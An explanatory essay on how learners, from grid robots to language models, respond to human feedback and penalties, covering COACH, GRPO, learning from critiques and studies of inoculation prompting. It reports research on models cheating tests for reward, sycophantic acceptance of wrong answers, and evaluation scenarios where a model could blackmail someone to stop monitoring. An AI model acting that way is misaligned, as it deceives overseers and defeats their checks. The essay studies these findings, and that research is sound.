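Inference needs a model of the person, and a learner with a wrong model can do worse than one that takes the signal literally. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. It tests *Q*-learning, TAMER and a corrected version of COACH on a grid of 100 squares, with simulated trainers who gave one of three kinds of feedback. When the feedback was the immediate reward for each step, *Q*-learning did well because it is designed for that signal. TAMER did badly because it is designed for feedback that already takes the future into account, so it chose the actions with the highest immediate reward.

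*Q*-learning also did well on that grid when the trainer gave labels or advantages, which seems to conflict with the story of Fido. The difference may be due to when the praise stops. Shah and colleagues show that a reward maximiser will copy the trainer's policy if each correct action earns 1 and each incorrect one earns 0, but their argument assumes that the praise never ends, whereas Fido's biscuits stop when he reaches the door. The comparison also used simulated trainers in one simple world, so it shows that a wrong assumption can impair learning, but not how often that would happen with real people.

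The garden example shows how the damage could spread. Suppose the owner cares only about the flowers but, in a foul mood, presses "bad" on five occasions when the robot crosses bare grass. A robot that treats every press as a lesson multiplies the odds in favour of "keep off the grass" by 9 each time. After five presses the odds are 59,049 to 1, and the robot avoids every lawn. Basic *Q*-learning would have lowered its estimates only for the places where the owner pressed the button. Because a literal reading generalises less, the robot can learn less from each press, but a mistaken press also affects its behaviour in fewer places.

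Allowing for bad moods creates the opposite risk. If the designers set the chance of a bad mood at 80% for an owner who is in fact calm and consistent, each press multiplies the odds by only 0.58 ÷ 0.42 = 1.4. The owner would have to press "bad" seven times to get the effect one press should have had. This may be the more serious error, because a machine that can attribute criticism to the critic's mood is harder to correct. More data should eventually expose a bad starting assumption, but Bahrpeyma points out that, with Bayesian methods in general, nothing guarantees this happens soon enough for the task.

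The person's model of the machine can also be wrong. The advantage depends on the learner's average, which trainers have to estimate from what they see. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), observers of learning robots credited them with goals and deliberate strategies that the algorithms may not have had. One observer thought that a program was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although nothing in its reward concerned safety. In the example of the route worth 4, if the robot's average is really 2 but the owner believes it is 6, the owner will signal −2 for an improvement. COACH would then make the robot less likely to improve, even though the owner had judged the route by the standard the algorithm assumes.

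People also change their feedback once they notice how a machine responds to it. Fido's owner would presumably stop giving him biscuits on the path after watching him walk up and down it for ten minutes. A robot in Fido's place, using an outdated model of the owner based on last week's feedback, might take the missing biscuits as a sign that the path was wrong.

Designers could reduce the guesswork by giving people more ways to respond. When Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens asked an open question, people offered praise and blame but also suggested corrections, demonstrations and facts about the room. Some people in the slider experiment accepted a milder penalty in order to explain it, so some owners might welcome a remote control with separate buttons for "never do that", "you've done better" and "not now". But owners may not stop to choose between the buttons when they are angry, which is when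 the choice would help the robot most.

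## What the human findings do and do not imply for training language models

After training a language model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further using scores that people or programs give its answers. A person who gives an answer a low score is much like the robot's owner pressing "bad". They may have a clear reason for the score, but the training uses only the number.

### What a low score changes

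Most of this training uses some version of the policy gradient. If *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *A* is the advantage (how much better or worse the answer is than the model's usual one), the update is:

new *θ* = old *θ* + *α* × *A* × ∇log *π*(*y* | *x*)

This is the COACH rule with a calculated advantage in place of the trainer's signal, because the gradient of a log-probability equals the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself. A negative advantage moves the model's weights (*θ*) in the direction that makes the answer less likely.

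A common method called GRPO estimates the advantage by generating several answers to the same prompt and subtracting their average score from each answer's score. If three of four answers score 1 and the fourth scores 0, the average is 0.75 and the failed answer has an advantage of −0.75. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) points out that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the tokens in steps that were correct. If all four answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so a fault that appears in every answer goes uncorrected.

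Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a refund that the shop doesn't offer. The model refuses rudely with probability 0.5, refuses politely with probability 0.3 and falsely promises the refund with probability 0.2. A rater gives the rude refusal a low score because of its tone. In the simplest set-up, with one adjustable number per answer, an advantage of −1 and *α* = 0.5, the update lowers the probability of the rude refusal to 0.41. It raises the probability of the polite refusal to 0.36, but also raises that of the false promise to 0.23. In a real model all answers depend on the same weights, so the update can also change replies to customers who never mentioned a refund.

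If the customer types "There's no need to be rude" instead, the model processes those words before it writes its next reply, so it can keep the refusal and change the tone. But its weights don't change, so the next customer may get the same rude refusal.

People who are free to teach in words describe the task as well as evaluating the learner. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) paired 104 teachers with 104 learners online. The learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes, and only the teacher could see what each shape was worth. After each of ten rounds, the teacher could send chat messages. Teachers evaluated the learner's play in 63% of rounds ("Not a good move") and described what was valuable in 34% ("I think Yellow is bad"). They relied more on description at the start and more on evaluation as the learner improved. People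 seem to give evaluation alone to learners who already understand most of the task, whereas a model trained on scores gets only evaluation from the start.

### Training on written criticism

Developers can also train a model on the criticism itself. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes doing this without scores. Two later papers directly compare written feedback with scores.

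In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt a problem, receive a written critique from a much larger model and try again. They wanted the first attempt to improve, since users rarely supply a critique in advance. Simply rewarding both attempts often didn't achieve this. On a logic puzzle about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, first-attempt accuracy was 35%, compared with 37% for a model trained on scores for single attempts. One of the other puzzles was an exception, with accuracy rising from 13% to 95%.

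Two further methods did better. The researchers trained the model either to produce its corrected second answer without seeing the critique or to predict the critique. First-attempt accuracy on the knights puzzle rose to 80% and 88%, respectively. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the gains were much smaller, from 53% to 55% and 57%.

The critic had 235 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and the learner had 8 billion, so a critique could contain part of a solution that the learner would not have found. A cleaner comparison kept the learner, the problems and the second attempt the same, but replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. The model trained on full critiques did better, which shows that the content of the criticism matters, though a critique may help either by explaining the mistake or by supplying the next step.

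Hübotter and colleagues avoided the larger critic. In their method, the model writes an answer, receives feedback and then recalculates how likely each token would have been if it had seen the feedback first. The advantage of a token is:

*A* = log(*π*(token | prompt, feedback) ÷ *π*(token | prompt))

In one of their examples, the model writes a line of code that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the feedback lowers the probability of the part that includes *n* from 0.8 to 0.1. That part's advantage is log(0.1 ÷ 0.8) = −2.1. If the word "return" is as likely as before, that word's advantage is zero. The update then penalizes the mistake without penalizing the rest of the line.

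On 131 programming problems, where the feedback included error messages and failed tests, this method reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO reached 41.2%. Some of the gain came from assigning a separate advantage to each token, but the method still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged the advantages into one number per answer. But the feedback often also included a correct solution that the model had written on another try. Describing what went wrong was most useful alongside an example of what to do instead. In a separate comparison after 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with a correct solution alone and 48.3% with both.

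The method also needs a model that can use criticism. Its advantage over GRPO was small in the smaller models, and it did worse than GRPO in one with 1.5 billion parameters. Both papers support explaining errors in code and puzzles to a model, but they don't show whether the same holds for wrongdoing such as deceit or cruelty.

### Rewarding misconduct with permission

Context can change what people learn from the same treatment. An actor who wins applause for playing a murderer doesn't conclude that audiences approve of murder. Researchers have found something similar in experiments where training encourages language models to behave badly.

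A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can begin to misbehave in other ways, a problem called emergent misalignment. For example, models trained to write insecure code have gone on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. In October 2025, two teams published a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, and leaves that instruction out afterwards.

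In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily it would learn both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English but still often used capitals. In another experiment, a training prompt describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the broader misalignment caused by training on insecure code. A prompt stating that the model's code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

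Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the technique in four settings. In one, they trained a model on programs that cheat by working only on the test case shown, and added an instruction asking for such programs. The model cheated less afterwards than one trained without the instruction, while unrelated instructions worked much less well. Wording also mattered in a setting about flattery, where changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the prompt far less effective.

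Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole during training. A simple policy-gradient example shows how this could work. With one adjustable number per answer, the gradient for the chosen answer is 1 − *p*, where *p* is its current probability. If cheating has a probability of 0.1, the push towards it is proportional to 0.9, but if the prompt has already raised that probability to 0.9, the push is proportional to only 0.1.

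A prompt has to be present during the training it is meant to influence. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, September 2026) tested whether developers could instead teach a model beforehand that cheating is acceptable. The models were trained on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so they could earn reward by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. One group received a prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. Another group was first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating on tests as a way to help developers find weaknesses.

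The documents led the models to describe cheating favourably, defend it in debate and approve of their own cheating answers. The researchers then trained all the groups until they cheated almost every time, and combined ten measures of misbehaviour into a score. Two of the measures came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law.

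Models trained with the permissive prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Models that had learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and those trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so the documents apparently made matters worse. Each group had only four or five training runs, but the ranges don't overlap, and the *p*-value of 0.008 is the lowest possible with so few runs.

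Documents could change the effect of later training when they created a new association. A model was trained on about 19,000 documents that linked cheating with judging acts by their consequences. After it then learned to cheat, it gave more weight to consequences when answering ethical questions. Jose and Stastny think the permissive documents failed because they had to override a link between cheating and bad character that the model had already learned from ordinary text. They tested one model and one set of problems, and they note that another group found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models it tested.

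Documents seem to work better when the training prompt refers back to them. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a marker and trained a model on documents that described it as the name of a special mode in which AI systems may misbehave. They then trained the model to give risky advice, with the marker in the prompt. When they tested it without the marker, it misbehaved on other topics 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that had seen the same prompts but not the documents. An ordinary inoculation prompt worked at least as well. The marker was also not the only trigger, since telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the marker, raised the rate to 37%.

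Behaviour suppressed by ordinary inoculation prompts can also return. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used training examples that lead a model to claim to be Hitler in about 31% of its replies when asked its name. Most of the models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" rarely or never did this afterwards, but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers put the prompt back. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the claim. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts bring back suppressed behaviour more strongly when the model's internal activity is more like its activity under the inoculation prompt.

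Inoculation prompting and *Shallow Beliefs* bear on punishment only by analogy, because the training in them encouraged misconduct instead of penalising it. They show that a stated permission can limit what a model learns from being rewarded for cheating, but not that a stated reason would limit or improve what it learns from a low score. If a rater marks a model down for refusing to explain how to open a lock, the model might become more willing to help with burglary. Adding "the user owns this lock" to the training prompt might prevent that, but it would take an experiment to find out.

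### Labels for the quality of evaluation

A developer can also describe the evaluator in the prompt. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues labeled each training example by how good its evaluation was. After training, they gave the model a label for a better evaluator than any it had encountered.

In one experiment, the model had to state whether a user's answer to a simple sum was correct. A simulated evaluator with a suggestibility *s* between 0.5 and 1.5 gave a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* for accepting it. Flattery therefore earned more reward than honesty with a gullible evaluator (*s* = 1.4) and less with a stricter one (*s* = 0.6). If the values of *s* are spread evenly, a model that can't tell evaluators apart earns the same average reward whether it accepts or rejects wrong answers.

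Without labels, the trained models accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. With labels, and a label of zero suggestibility at the end, they accepted 21.6%. Models trained with shuffled labels accepted 47.6%, so the extra text alone didn't help. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs with correct labels. In six of them the model learned to use the labels well, but in the other three it remained sycophantic.

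The other experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased writing. The model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels. The original model, which had not been trained on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%. The labels undid part of the damage from bad training data, but leaving the data out would have worked better. Both experiments used small models and artificial tasks, and the researchers present them as a proof of concept. The researchers also knew exactly how biased or gullible each evaluator was, whereas a developer with real raters would have to estimate this.

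### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Raters are people, so findings about how people punish may well apply to the scores they give. Findings about how offenders respond to punishment are much harder to apply to a language model, because it is a different kind of learner.

The findings apply imperfectly even to raters, because the revenge experiments studied people who had just lost money or marks to someone selfish, while a paid rater comparing two summaries of a news story has lost nothing. Onlookers in the Zurich trust game punished less than victims did, so a typical rater may have little wish to make anyone suffer or to hear an apology. A user who has lost an afternoon's work to a chatbot's invented instructions is closer to a victim, so developers who treat that user's thumbs-down like a paid rater's score combine two kinds of signal.

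Developers also pool the judgements of many people. If one rater marks an answer down because it is too long and another because it is too short, both scores push the model away from the answer without pushing it towards the right length. A person facing two critics could hear that they disagreed. Pooling does limit the effect of one rater's lapses, which barely change an average of thousands. But an onlooker needs to know something about the punisher to work out what a penalty means, and averaging removes that information.

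Raters seldom find out whether the lesson was understood. In the anagram game, punishing satisfied people only when the offender admitted that the greed was wrong. A rater submits a score and moves on, and the model may not change until a training run weeks later. A user who complains in a chat may get an apology within seconds, but that doesn't prove the model has reformed. The models in *Shallow Beliefs* expressed the attitudes that the researchers wanted and then misbehaved more than the other models. People's apologies can be insincere too, but a person who apologises will usually remember the complaint the next day, while a model may not.

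The most basic difference between punishing a person and training a model is how the penalty takes effect. An offender may accept a punishment, resent it, or pay the fine and carry on. In ordinary training, the score is assigned after the model has finished writing and is never shown to it. The update changes the weights directly, so the model has no opportunity to judge the penalty unfair or to accept it and carry on as before. Duff's requirement that the offender should stay free to reject the message has no counterpart in this process.

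The model's processing of its situation still matters. The gradient depends on the prompt, which is how an inoculation prompt can alter what training teaches. Here the model interprets the task, not the penalty. In the method that Hübotter and colleagues use, the model also processes the criticism, and the result determines which tokens to discourage. That is closer to a reprimand than a score is, and a misreading of the criticism would directly affect the weight updates. So whether the comparison with a reprimand holds depends partly on the training method.

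### Whether people want a machine to understand

Even if developers built models that could learn from a reprimand, it isn't clear that people who are angry with a machine want it to understand them. They might only want to condemn it, or to see something bad happen to it.

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) found that people wanted to punish AI systems and robots for legal offences, even though they didn't expect punishment to deter the machines or achieve retribution. They did think machines could learn from their mistakes. The paper suggests that people may hope mainly for reform, which would fit a wish to teach.

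People's behaviour is less consistent with that. *Till I can get my satisfaction*, a review by Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), describes an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program divided a shared fund unfairly. People gave up some of their own money so that the program would get less, and later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. They can hardly have expected the program to feel the loss. They may have been expressing disapproval, making the totals more equal or doing what they would have done to a person. Ungless and colleagues think such behaviour may reflect a wish for the AI to suffer, but any of these three motives could produce it without such a wish.

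People's willingness to punish a robot also depends on the setting. Lee, Ruijten and Frank (2021) ran two studies with videos of a robot that admitted to wrongdoing, and a third in a laboratory. People watching online were sometimes willing to punish the robot, apparently more because it seemed to lack emotions than because it seemed responsible for its actions. People in the laboratory were unwilling to blame or punish it. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes the wider evidence on blame as mixed, with some studies finding that people judge machines less harshly than humans and others finding as much blame or more.

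*It's the AI's fault, not mine* points out that AI systems don't suffer the usual consequences of blame, and that people tend to blame them when it suits their own interests. An employee who sends out a report full of errors has a reason to give the software a low rating even if their own instructions were bad, and that rating is partly a message to their manager.

These studies don't separate a wish to be understood from a wish to condemn, because none of them made people choose between the two. The slider experiment could be adapted to offer that choice. After a chatbot treated them unfairly, participants could choose either a severe penalty with no explanation or a milder one with an explanation that the developers would use in training. Experimenters would tell some participants that the chatbot can't be changed. If those participants still chose the milder penalty with an explanation,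 that would suggest that people care about stating the reason for its own sake. If people chose it only when the chatbot could change, that would suggest that they want reform.

Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which neither punishing an AI system nor punishing its developers satisfies the people it has harmed. Improving the training signal wouldn't necessarily close that gap. A victim who wants a company to admit fault won't be satisfied to hear that the model's next version is less likely to repeat the error.

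### Practical suggestions

Four suggestions follow fairly naturally from the human evidence, but experiments on language models support them to very different degrees.

The best-tested lesson is to use new cases to check what a model has learned. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. That rose to 22.3% when the same questions came with an instruction to put the answer into a code template. Developers therefore need to test new questions in the format of the training data as well as in everyday formats. They also need to test what the model does, since the models in *Shallow Beliefs* would have passed a test of stated attitudes.

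Attaching reasons to low scores has been partly tested. In tests where the reasons came from larger models or automatic checks, it improved performance in puzzles, mathematics and code. Human criticism may be harder to learn from. The punishers in Zurich rated retribution low as a motive although much of their behaviour was retributive, so a rater's stated reason may not be the real one. A rater with 200 answers to review may also write "bad tone" on most of them.

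Recording what the rater knew has also been partly tested, if the labels used by Harris and colleagues count as a version of it. A developer might record whether the rater ran the code, checked the sources or knew how the advice turned out. Knowing the outcome matters because people in the dice game punished bad luck more than bad choices. A rater who has just learned that a recommended share lost half its value may mark down advice that was sensible when the model gave it. If developers recorded what each rater had seen, they could give that score less weight or train on it with a label.

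Evidence that anger, luck and a wish for retribution all affect how severely people punish suggests that the intensity of a rating should not be treated as the size of the error, but this idea has not been tested in language models. Pass-or-fail scores avoid the problem but treat a spelling mistake and a fatal dose of medicine as equally bad. A developer could test the idea by training three copies of a model. The first would be trained on raters' scores from 1 to 10, the second on the same scores reduced to good or bad, and the third on separate answers to "How annoyed are you?" and "How much harm could this do?", with only the harm answer setting the size of the update. If the third copy made fewer dangerous mistakes on new questions without getting worse at other tasks, it would be worth asking raters about harm separately.
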